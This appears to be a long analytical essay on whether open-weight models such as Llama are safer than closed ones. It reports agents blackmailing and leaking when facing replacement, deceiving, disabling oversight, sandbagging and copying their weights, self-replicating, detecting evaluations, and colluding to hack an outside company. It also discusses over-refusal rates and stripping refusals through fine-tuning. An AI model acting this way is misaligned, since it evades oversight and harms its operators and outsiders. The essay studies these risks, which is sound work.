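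Good figures on how long people keep running outdated models are hard to find, partly because nobody tracks downloaded copies, but there are a few hints. Cloud company Vultr's *Llama 3.1 (405B) Validation Testing* gives performance results for the 405B model on a page last updated in March 2026, some 20 months after Meta released the model. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* examined Llama 3 and 3.1 as late as August 2026. Vultr presumably expected some customers to use the model, but neither source gives a figure for how many people depend on these models. More users might adopt corrected versions than the number of scattered copies suggests. If most people use Llama through a few big cloud services, those services could move many users to a corrected version at once.

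Mowshowitz grants that public scrutiny is an advantage overall, but says it works only if everyone who runs a system wants it to be safe in the same sense. A bank that runs Linux installs a security update because a break-in would hurt the bank. But suppose a company's chatbot flatters its users and researchers publish a version of the model that flatters less. If flattery keeps users coming back, the company has a reason to keep the flawed model, even though it harms its customers. Closed developers have the same incentive, but pressure on one of them can change the model for everyone who uses it, while each operator of an open model decides separately.

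### Is Llama with Llama Guard safer than a closed model?

Zuckerberg says that Llama with safety systems such as Llama Guard will "likely be safer" than closed models, which is the one claim he makes that people can check against figures.

Meta's technical report measures the filter's effect with two rates. The violation rate is how often a model gives an answer that breaks Meta's safety rules, and the false refusal rate is how often it declines a harmless request. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the first and be useless, so the two belong together. With the filter checking both requests and answers, violations by the 405B model changed as follows:

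| Language | Change in violation rate | Change in false refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | −86% | +102% |
| German | −77% | +37% |
| Hindi | −71% | +62% |
| French | −59% | +29% |
| Thai | −51% | +39% |
| Italian | −48% | +27% |

These are relative changes. Suppose, for illustration, that Llama alone gave 10 bad answers to 100 prompts designed to provoke them, and refused 5 of 100 harmless requests. In English, the filter would cut the bad answers to between 1 and 2, but it would also raise the refusals to about 10. For specialised advice in English, Meta reported a smaller drop in violations, of 70%.

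Meta also reported that Llama 405B with Llama Guard was at least as safe as two competing systems in every language the model supported, with a competitive rate of false refusals. That would support Zuckerberg's argument. But Meta used private test questions, and it left the competitors unnamed because, as it acknowledged, outsiders could not reproduce the results. This is odd evidence for an argument about the benefits of public scrutiny. Mowshowitz, who read the whole report, wrote that he found it impossible to understand what these figures meant.

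People outside Meta have since tested Llama Guard 3 and got much worse results than Meta did. In Meta's own test, the filter recognised 93% of unsafe answers in English and wrongly flagged 4% of safe ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that it caught 21.8% of harmful prompts and let through 97.3% of harmless ones. The best of the ten filters he tested, a Qwen model, caught 82%. The gap between 93% and 21.8% looks worse than it is, because Young tested requests rather than answers, and most of his harmful prompts were jailbreaks, wordings devised to trick a model. But the 30% average across two dozen other benchmarks suggests that the filter does far better on Meta's test than on other people's.

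MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades the models themselves in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. It sends each system a set of hazardous prompts and compares the share of bad answers with that of a reference model built from two of the safest small open models. "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many bad answers as the reference, and "Very Good" means fewer than half as many. The benchmark isn't fully independent of Meta, because the paper describing it, *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang, Vanschoren and others, 2025), has co-authors from several AI companies, including Meta. *SafetyFlow* (2025) also compares models, measuring how often they give harmful answers. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) scores whether an answer is safe for the particular person asking, which is close to the earlier case of a patient with an allergy.

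| Test | Llama | Closed models | Another open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons, grade | 3.1 405B: Good | GPT-4o: Good; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: Very Good | Gemma 2 9B: Very Good |
| *SafetyFlow*, harmful answers (lower is better) | 3.3 70B: 17.1% | GPT-4.1: 9.9%; Claude Sonnet 4: 4.7% | Phi-4-Mini: 5.2% |
| *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, safety score (higher is better) | 3.1 70B: 18.4 | GPT-4o: 31.9; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 63.8 | Gemma 2 27B: 17.2 |

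Llama beats none of these closed models, though it did beat a smaller one, GPT-4o mini, which scored only 7.4 on the last test. Prompting the models to reason about the user's situation before answering raised Llama's score on that test to 40.0, but GPT-4o and Claude improved too. A filter might also have helped. MLCommons raised its grade for Mistral Large, a French model, from "Fair" to "Good" when a moderation filter checked the output. It lists no filter with Llama, so Llama's grade applies to the model alone and not to the combination of model and filter that Zuckerberg had in mind.

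Llama does better on another ordinary failure, making things up. According to *HalluLens* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B was wrong on 26.8% of the factual questions it answered, against 45.2% for GPT-4o. But it also declined 56.8% of the questions it should have answered, while GPT-4o declined only 4.1%. Out of 100 questions, Llama would give about 32 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and GPT-4o about 53 right and 43 wrong. For someone asking about drug doses, fewer wrong answers may well be worth the extra refusals.

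Overall, the outside results don't support the claim that Llama with its filter is likely to be safer, but they don't show that openness makes models unsafe either. Microsoft's small open Phi-4-Mini nearly matched Claude, while OLMo, the most transparent model that MLCommons graded, was the only one to get "Poor". In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI reported that the cost of breaking safeguards varied more than a hundredfold among four leading closed models. How carefully a developer works seems to matter more than whether it publishes the weights.

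Llama Guard also protects users only if their operator turns it on. It roughly doubles false refusals in English, so some operators will be tempted to leave it off.

### How the steps combine

Because a flaw has to get through every step before anyone is safer, the shares multiply. Let *f* be the share of flaws that someone finds, *r* the share of those that someone traces and fixes, and *a* the share of deployed copies that adopt the fixes. If the flaws are equally harmful and equally common in use, the share of people's exposure to them that disappears is

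*f* × *r* × *a*

Here is an illustrative example, with invented numbers:

| | Flaws found | Of those, fixed | Copies updated | Exposure removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open model | 90% | 80% | 30% | 21.6% |
| Closed model | 50% | 80% | 100% | 40% |

Outsiders find nearly twice as many flaws in the open model, but fixes to the closed model remove nearly twice as much exposure. The open model would remove more only if 0.9 × 0.8 × *a* exceeded 0.4, which requires *a*, the share of copies updated, to be above about 56%. The 80% applies to both models and cancels out, so the threshold is the ratio of the two discovery rates, 50 to 90. Even if outsiders found every flaw in the open model, at least half of its copies would have to be updated to match the closed model's reduction in exposure.

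The example favors closed developers by assuming that they fix flaws as readily as a whole community does. If the closed developer fixed only 40% of what it found, perhaps because fixing the rest would hurt its business, it would remove 20% of the exposure, and the open model would remove slightly more with only 30% of copies updated. The 100% update rate for the closed model is also optimistic. Closed developers often keep older versions available for a while because their customers dislike sudden changes too.

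The example starts both models with the same exposure, leaves out how long each step takes, and assumes that fixes create no new flaws, although the retrained Llama Guard shows that they can. It still shows which facts Zuckerberg would need. Everything he says about transparency bears on *f* and, to some extent, on *r*. He says nothing about *a*, and there is too little data on it to say with confidence which side of the threshold Llama is on.

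### Who checks the closed developers?

Zuckerberg's defenders can fairly reply that judgments about closed models are mostly guesswork as well. If a company says it found half of the flaws in its model and fixed most of them, outsiders have to take its word for it. According to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, developers measure safety privately, against standards they set themselves, and have no obligation to publish the results. Young left commercial filters out of his comparison because their terms of service restrict this sort of testing. In one edition of its benchmark, MLCommons lists systems whose makers had prohibited testing or asked it to omit the results, including xAI's Grok 3 and a model from Tencent.

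The third name on that list is Nvidia's Nemotron, a model built on Llama, so reluctance isn't confined to closed developers. But Nvidia had published Nemotron's weights, so anyone who doubted its safety could download the model and test it. Outsiders can't do that with a model that exists only on its developer's machines, and they may not even be able to tell whether the version they tested last month is still the one in use.

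This is a strong reason to distrust claims that closed models are safe, and it may be the best argument for openness on ordinary failures. But it doesn't get fixes into copies already in use. It also doesn't strictly require public weights, since a regulator could make closed developers let independent testers in and publish what they find. Those testers, though, would probably look for problems the regulator had thought of. No regulator would have asked Freund to investigate the slow logins that led him to the XZ backdoor.

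## Can outside scrutiny prevent loss of control over an open model?

The XZ backdoor stayed in place while people removed it. People may have less time to stop a model that replicates itself or pursues its goal too far, which are Zuckerberg's "more futuristic" examples of unintentional harm.

Protecting people from such a model involves three jobs: finding out that it has a dangerous tendency, keeping it out of settings where that tendency could do damage, and, if that fails, stopping the copies that are already running. Outsiders can help a lot with the first. For the second they have to persuade whoever runs the model, and for the third they need control of the machines it runs on.

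According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta wants an open AI world. Is that a good idea?*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google to speak about its dangers, told Wired that open source works well for operating systems, but that people can't scrutinise AI models in the same way. Outsiders have scrutinised models, including Llama, more successfully than his comment suggests.

### What outsiders have learned about self-replication

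In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested the middle-sized Llama 3.1 model, which has 70 billion weights. They connected it to an agent program that let it issue commands on a computer and read the results, then told it to make a running copy of itself on the same machine. They counted a trial as a success only if, without human help, the model produced a copy that worked like the original and kept running separately from it.

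Llama succeeded in copying itself in 5 of 10 trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion weights, in 9 of 10. Neither model refused, which suggested to Pan and colleagues that the models' safety training might not have covered such requests. In three trials Llama failed to identify what copying itself required, sometimes missing, for example, that the copy would need its own language model. In another failed trial, an agent shut down the server running its own model after identifying the server as a possible obstacle.

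*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a post on LessWrong, called the experiment "rather crude". The agent mostly had to copy files, start programs and check for errors, in about 30 steps. The logs show that its folder already contained scripts for starting both the agent and the model. Ten trials are also too few to establish that Qwen was really better at the task than Llama. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 19% and 81%.

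Pan and colleagues also reported two more alarming scenarios but gave no success rates for them. In one, the agent copied itself before being shut down, but only because the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown signal and prompted the agent to copy itself. In the other, they told the agent to give its copy the instruction to replicate.

Ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, so copying alone is hardly a new danger. A language model may be better at getting around obstacles. In one trial, the computer lacked the usual tools for checking whether a connection was free, so the model wrote its own, which took about seven attempts at fixing the code. This is still far from surviving outside a test environment. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, applies a tougher standard, which also requires a model to be able to earn money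 and buy more computing power with it. The LessWrong post concluded that the models hadn't met that standard, but that the study had plausibly proved they could copy themselves.

The study by Pan and colleagues is the kind of scrutiny Zuckerberg had in mind. They chose Llama and Qwen partly because they could run both on their own machines and watch everything that happened. They recommended that developers train future models to refuse such instructions. According to the post, this would probably achieve little, since a user could instead describe which files to copy and which program to start. A model that refused requests like those would be of little use for ordinary work on a computer.

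Their other reason for choosing open-weight models is more awkward for Zuckerberg. An agent built on a closed model sends its requests to the developer's servers, as does any copy it makes of itself, so the developer can stop both by switching off the servers. A copy of a Llama agent includes the model's weights, so it can keep running without Meta.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has mostly tested the separate skills that a model would need to replicate across the internet, such as obtaining computing power on its own. Its set of tests for these skills is called RepliBench. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put the success rate on its self-replication evaluations at 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025. AISI found that several of the skills were improving, "but only in controlled, simplified environments". Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work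 accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* gave the rise as from under 5% to over 60%. It also reported AISI's caveat that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The models had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers, and AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

High scores on separate skills can exaggerate a model's ability to carry out a whole escape. Suppose an escape took five steps and a model managed each of them 60% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete all five only about 8% of the time, though a persistent agent could try again.

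In May 2026 Palisade, the group that had removed Llama's safety training so cheaply, tested whether AI agents could break into a computer, install a model there and start it running. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, success rates rose within a year from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. The conditions were favourable, because Palisade told the agents to replicate, gave them the tools and pointed them at machines with deliberate security flaws. Outside experts told Live Science that moving such large files, about 119 gigabytes in one case, would probably be noticed on a monitored network, and that the largest models would need too much hardware to spread this way.

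Openness affected what the agents could copy. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explained that models such as Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so in the experiment they installed Qwen on the new machine instead. Qwen could install itself. A closed model would first have to steal its weights to do the same, whereas anyone, including an agent running on an open model, can download that model's weights. The study complicates this comparison, though, because the closed models in it spread an open one.

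### Goals pursued too far

Zuckerberg's other example, a model that pursues its goal to the point of harming people, is harder to test than self-replication. Researchers can tell a model to replicate, but if they tell it to do harm, the harm comes from the instruction and not from pursuing a goal too far. They have to build situations in which doing harm would help the model reach its goal.

Meta has published several such tests of Muse Spark, a later model that it launched inside its own assistant. In one, from Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of April 2026, the model manages email at a simulated company. It receives information that the company's new direction conflicts with the model's assigned goal, or that someone plans to replace the model or restrict its autonomy. Muse Spark took a harmful action, such as blackmail or leaking secrets, in 47.7% of cases. Google's Gemini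 3.1 Pro did so in about 51%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta acknowledges that the test is less realistic because it gives the model no ethical way to keep its goal. Meta also points out that it had not deployed Muse Spark as an agent of this kind.

Scale AI, an outside company, gave Muse Spark a choice between a safe tool and a dangerous one that would do the job equally well, and then put it under pressure. The model picked the dangerous tool in 24.5% of cases, most often when time was short. A reviewer who relied on the model's written reasoning would have missed a quarter of the misaligned cases.

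Outsiders also found worrying behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, the model Zuckerberg launched with his letter. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting AI deception, lists the model in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) among five that it had found could deceive in pursuit of a goal their developers didn't want. Between them, the five models disabled oversight mechanisms, tried to copy their weights elsewhere and deliberately underperformed on tests. The other four were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so testers didn't need published weights to discover the problem.

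In all of these tests, a model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. GPT-5.4 and Claude may have scored zero in the simulated company because they are better behaved, or because they could tell that the company wasn't real.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because its engineers wrote software that detected the tests. A language model may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it to, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that it rose from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in experimental models. Some models searched for the file containing the program that would grade them.

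Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn leads, tested Muse Spark before its release and observed the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. Muse Spark often described a scenario as an "alignment test", sometimes mentioning Apollo by name, and reasoned that it should behave well because its safety was being evaluated.

Meta then checked how far this affected its own results. It used a language model to search Muse Spark's written reasoning for any suspicion of a test, and compared the answers given with and without it. Meta reports in its summary that 3 of 20 evaluations were affected. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the model showed no awareness in some of the 20, and Meta's detailed comparison covers only 10. In all three affected evaluations, Muse Spark did better when it was suspicious. Given questions it lacked the information to answer, it correctly declined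 to answer 82% of the time when it suspected a test and 57% when it didn't. Asked about missing images, it made something up 14% of the time when suspicious and 32% otherwise.

Meta acknowledges that other differences between the two groups of answers could explain these gaps. It found no sign of the problem in its tests for dangerous capabilities. It also warns that a model can act on a suspicion without writing it down.

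Another result in the same report bears more directly on Zuckerberg's case for public scrutiny. On average, 17.6% of Muse Spark's samples from publicly available tests expressed suspicion that it was being tested, compared with only 1.0% of samples from internal tests that nobody had discussed in public. Meta offers two explanations. The internal scenarios may have looked more realistic, or the model's training data may have included discussions of the public tests. If the second is right, publishing a test can change how later models behave on it, because developers train models on much of the internet, including what people write there about testing models. Ordinary software such as Linux doesn't have this problem. Open testers may therefore need to keep some of their best tests private.

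Defenders of openness have a good reply, because access to a model's internals helps testers deal with models that behave differently when they suspect a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, to see whether such suspicions changed its behavior. Removing its remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anyone with the weights of an open model can run the same kind of experiment on it.

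They can also look for unwritten signs that a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic examined the internal values of its model Mythos Preview and found signs of evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the written reasoning revealed it in only 0.8%. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) also examines a model's internals for differences between tests and real use. Apollo Research thinks outside evaluators need access to a model's full reasoning and internal values, permission to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. Llama's users have had nearly all of this since its release. Meta couldn't compare Muse Spark's evaluation awareness with that of rival models because it couldn't see their full reasoning.

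So access to a model's weights does help outsiders learn whether it might escape its operators' control, though not with certainty. However, Apollo isn't asking for public release. It suggests that evaluators could do the most sensitive work in protected, isolated facilities, where selected testers would have the same tools that a public release would give them.

### From a warning to a machine that is switched off

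Discovering a dangerous tendency helps only if someone acts on it. Most public scrutiny of an open model comes too late to influence the initial decision to release it, because outsiders can't download the weights before then. Until release, the model is tested only by the developer and any partners it invites, as with a closed model.

After the release, each operator decides whether to heed a warning, just as they decide whether to apply fixes for ordinary errors. An operator who ignores a warning about wrong health advice mostly harms their own users, but if a model can spread, one careless operator might endanger everyone else. In some theories of catastrophe, a new ability also appears suddenly during training or after a later change, so there may be no warning to publish.

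Stopping a running copy is even harder, because Meta can't recall its models, and Newton doubted in Platformer that the company could build a "killswitch" for them. The people who own the computers could still turn them off. A cloud company can shut down machines it rents out, and few places can run a large model. Smaller models can run in more places. Pan and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B on computers with mid-range graphics chips, so its copies wouldn't need a data centre. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reported researchers' concern that shutting down one infected computer would not be enough if working copies already existed elsewhere.

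In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, whose website many developers use to share open models. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation would score them. This comes close to Zuckerberg's second example, since the agents pursued their task well beyond anything their operators wanted.

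OpenAI could contain the agents because they ran on systems it controlled. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it afterwards paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. But controlling the systems didn't help OpenAI notice the attack quickly. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents had probably been responsible until the 20th, a week after the attack ended.

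Meta disclosed a case of its own on 5 August. Five days later, Zuckerberg published a long essay that again argued for open-source AI and warned against concentrating control of it. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quoted Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit. He pointed to at least three occasions when AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable.

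These incidents show that agents can exceed their limits in ways that harm other organisations, but not that open models do so more often, because the models involved belonged to developers who could pause them. Comparing open and closed models would also be hard, because the most capable models are mostly closed and their developers keep records of what their agents do. If a downloaded model broke into a company's computers, the victim might never learn which model it was.

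### More developers, more chances

Critics of the letter have reversed Raymond's slogan, arguing that a public release lets more people experiment with a model as well as examine it, and that any one of them might lose control of it. In ordinary software, one person in a thousand can make a flaw less dangerous by finding it and publishing a fix. But if one developer in a thousand loses control of a system that can spread, the care taken by the other 999 may not help.

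Let *p* be the chance that any one developer suffers a serious loss of control in a given year, and *n* the number of developers working with sufficiently capable models. If each developer's fate is independent of the others', the chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The figures in the table are illustrative, since nobody knows the real value of *p*.

| Developers | Yearly chance for each | Chance of at least one failure in a year |
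|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.0005% | 0.5% |

Going from 5 developers to 1,000 raises the yearly chance from 0.5% to 63%. If scrutiny made every developer ten times safer, the chance would fall to 9.5%, still 19 times the risk with five developers. To bring it back to 0.5%, scrutiny would have to make each developer 200 times safer, because there are 200 times as many.

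The independence assumption matters a great deal because developers who build on the same version of Llama share its faults, and so are likely to fail together or not at all. In the extreme case where a single shared fault decided every outcome, the chance of any failure would stay at 0.1% however many developers there were. But if a failure did happen, they would all fail at once, which may well be worse.

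Giving everyone the same *p* is also unrealistic. Most people who download a model want to adapt it to a modest purpose, and never give it the tools or computing power it would need to get out of control. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 do risky work, with a 0.1% chance each, and the other 990 have a 0.001% chance each. The combined chance is then about 2%. Critics who treat every download as equally risky exaggerate the danger.

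A better reply on Zuckerberg's behalf is that openness could lower *p*. Researchers can use open weights to study how deception and evaluation awareness arise, and what they learn may help every developer, including closed ones. Independent testers may also catch a dangerous tendency that five secretive companies would all have missed. If published research cuts *p* tenfold, 50 developers together are about as safe as 5 were without it. The reply could succeed if openness greatly improves shared knowledge while adding only a few developers capable of causing a disaster. Zuckerberg gives no estimate of either effect, and his critics have none either.

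Better knowledge also has to reach the developers most likely to fail. Suppose that 990 developers adopt the improved methods and each reduce their chance of failure to 0.01%, while 10 ignore the research and each have a 1% chance. The chance of at least one failure is then about 18%, and those 10 developers account for about as much of the risk as the other 990 combined.

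## What should a released model's risk be compared with?

Some people will want to misuse a model that anyone can download. Zuckerberg would judge this risk by whether the model enables more harm than a quick search would, since developers train models on what is already on the internet.

Comparing a model's risk with that of search results makes some sense. If a model recites instructions that anyone could have found in a minute, it adds almost nothing to the danger, and it would be odd to restrict the model but not the web page. Zuckerberg's reason for the comparison, that models are trained on information already on the internet, is weaker. A chemistry graduate has also learned nearly everything from published books, yet could help a would-be poisoner much more than the books could. A model may similarly explain a confusing step, spot a mistake or write a working program for someone who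 would never have managed with search results alone. Testers therefore have to compare what people can do with and without the model, because knowing where its information came from isn't enough.

### Marginal risk

The risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do is called its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it. Their 25 authors included Joelle Pineau of Meta and Stefano Maffulli, the critic of Meta's "open source" label. One of their examples is the use of software to turn ordinary photographs of someone into sexual images without that person's consent:

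1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out. Here it is mostly individuals and online groups, who target public figures and people they know.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Establish the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit coordinates removals across several of them.
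4. Look for evidence of added risk. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict one particular person, and people with no expertise can then use the result. Developers of closed models can enforce limits on such use.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so withdrawing them isn't feasible, though the authorities could act against versions tailored for abuse.
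6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk here. They reach the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Hackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open ones. But the researchers wrote in early 2024 and assumed defenders would keep their better access to the best tools.

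The image example also shows that a search engine isn't always the right comparison, because it can't make a fake picture of a particular person. A skilled Photoshop user can, but slowly. For other harms, a closed model may be the more useful comparison. Kapoor and colleagues recommend checking how well a closed model's safeguards work before assuming it is safer.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applies its six steps for assessing risk to seven earlier studies of misuse and finds the analysis incomplete in six of them. That doesn't make those six wrong, but by themselves they can't show that open models increase the risk or that open models are harmless.

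Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. Those dangers would include the entirely new harms that Zuckerberg foresees. The method also leaves out scenarios in which AI takes over, so it doesn't help with the gravest cases that Zuckerberg counts as unintentional harm.

### The US government's answer

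On 30 July 2024, a week after the letter, the US government published its own assessment, which President Biden had ordered the previous October. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, wrote the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. In its announcement, NTIA limited its advice against restrictions to "currently available systems".

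NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with public weights than with a closed model, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from open models already in circulation. Few risks were easy to assess on all three comparisons.

NTIA thought that no current model, open or closed, helped people with weapons more than public sources on the internet did. It added that information might not be the main obstacle, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and the skill to use them. On hacking, it noted that attack tools had been getting easier to obtain for years. It thought that in the near term, open weights might help attackers most with phishing and other forms of deception.

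NTIA acknowledged that it could infer little about future models from this. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence justifying a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model had been released. As a partial remedy, NTIA suggested monitoring the leading closed models, since open ones would probably have similar abilities within months or years.

Zuckerberg could fairly claim support from NTIA for releasing Llama 3.1, but not for the general thesis that open AI will be safer, because NTIA explicitly left open whether later models should be treated differently.

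### Meta's own tests

Meta compared Llama 3.1 with the internet in two studies described in its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

In one study of hacking, Meta recruited 62 of its own employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems and half with technical jobs but no such expertise. Each spent an hour on a simulated break-in using the internet, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty using the internet and Llama 405B. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed and how long the phases took.

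*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the novices completed 22% more phases with Llama and spent about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6% fewer and saved less than two minutes per phase. Neither change in the number of phases was statistically significant, meaning chance could easily explain it. No novice finished a whole challenge, even with Llama's help.

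This is less reassuring than Meta's phrase "insignificant uplift" suggests. Results varied so much from person to person that, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge, the study could detect only large effects. A real improvement of 22% among novices might have gone unproven. Everyone also did the challenge without Llama first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. But some volunteers were short of time in the second hour, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers, which could have hidden a benefit.

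The other study dealt with chemical and biological weapons. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, from obtaining the agent to releasing it. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience. The control teams used only the internet, and the rest also had Llama, connected to web search, programming tools and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored each plan for accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and chance of success.

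Meta found no significant improvement in the plans, either across all the teams or when it separated chemical from biological attacks and the 70B model from the 405B. It says a preliminary study confirmed that the sample was large enough. But its account of the main study doesn't give the number of teams or their scores, so outsiders can't judge how large an effect it might have missed. The specialists also assessed only plans, and nobody tried to make anything.

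For phishing, Meta instead compared Llama 405B with other models. Wan and colleagues had several models each try to trick a victim simulated by another language model in 250 test cases. Human graders who checked a small sample gave Llama 405B an average of 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 2.90. Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama was unlikely to pose a greater risk than models already available.

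That may well be right, but Zuckerberg's standard is a search engine, which can't hold a persuasive conversation with thousands of strangers at once. Llama clearly gave scammers something new by that standard, though it added little to what they could get from GPT-4 Turbo and rival open models.

### Testing the version an attacker would use

Mowshowitz's more basic objection to Meta's tests was that the testers needed a version of Llama without refusals, because the refusals are so easy to remove. Ideally, they would also be able to train it further and connect it to other software. He wrote that Meta had to "test the thing you are irreversibly causing to exist in the future". He thought we could learn little from the finding of insignificant uplift unless the testers had a deliberately unsafe version.

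Meta's tests only partly address Mowshowitz's concerns. For the phishing test, Wan and colleagues used "helpful-only" versions of Llama, which don't have the usual safety training. They describe the hacking results as risk "without guardrail mitigations", which seems to mean that separate filters such as Llama Guard were off. They don't say whether the model itself could still refuse, and Meta doesn't say whether it could in the weapons study either. The weapons teams did have a model connected to useful tools, as Mowshowitz wanted. Meta doesn't report giving volunteers in the hacking or weapons study a model further trained for the harmful task.

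A year later, OpenAI ran a test much closer to what he had asked for. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI accepts that a proper assessment should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify an open model.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who couldn't build the model from scratch but could train it further. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For hacking, they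 trained it on 264 practice challenges.

One biology test shows why it matters which version is tested. It asks for written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The released model scored roughly zero because it refused to answer. After the malicious training, it scored higher than the experts. Someone who tested only the released version would have learned that it refuses such questions, but almost nothing about what it could do.

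The modified model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on every internal biology test but one, where it was one point ahead. The extra training made little difference to its hacking ability. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the exercises that simulated an attack on a whole network. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the company's "High" level of danger, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

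Wallace and colleagues criticise developers of earlier open-weight models for estimating harm from how often the released model refuses, citing the Llama 3 report among others. This criticism is a little unfair to Meta, which also studied what people could do with Llama. OpenAI tested a more dangerous version of its model, but only on exam-like tasks and without human attackers.

For biology, they compared their model with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. If OpenAI's safeguards stop some of those attempts, real attackers get less than that from o3, and a downloadable model of equal ability would add more risk than the similar scores suggest.

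### What novices managed in a laboratory

The best evidence about what people can do comes from a trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to order from a list that included irrelevant ones.

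The main measure was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind that laboratories commonly use. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

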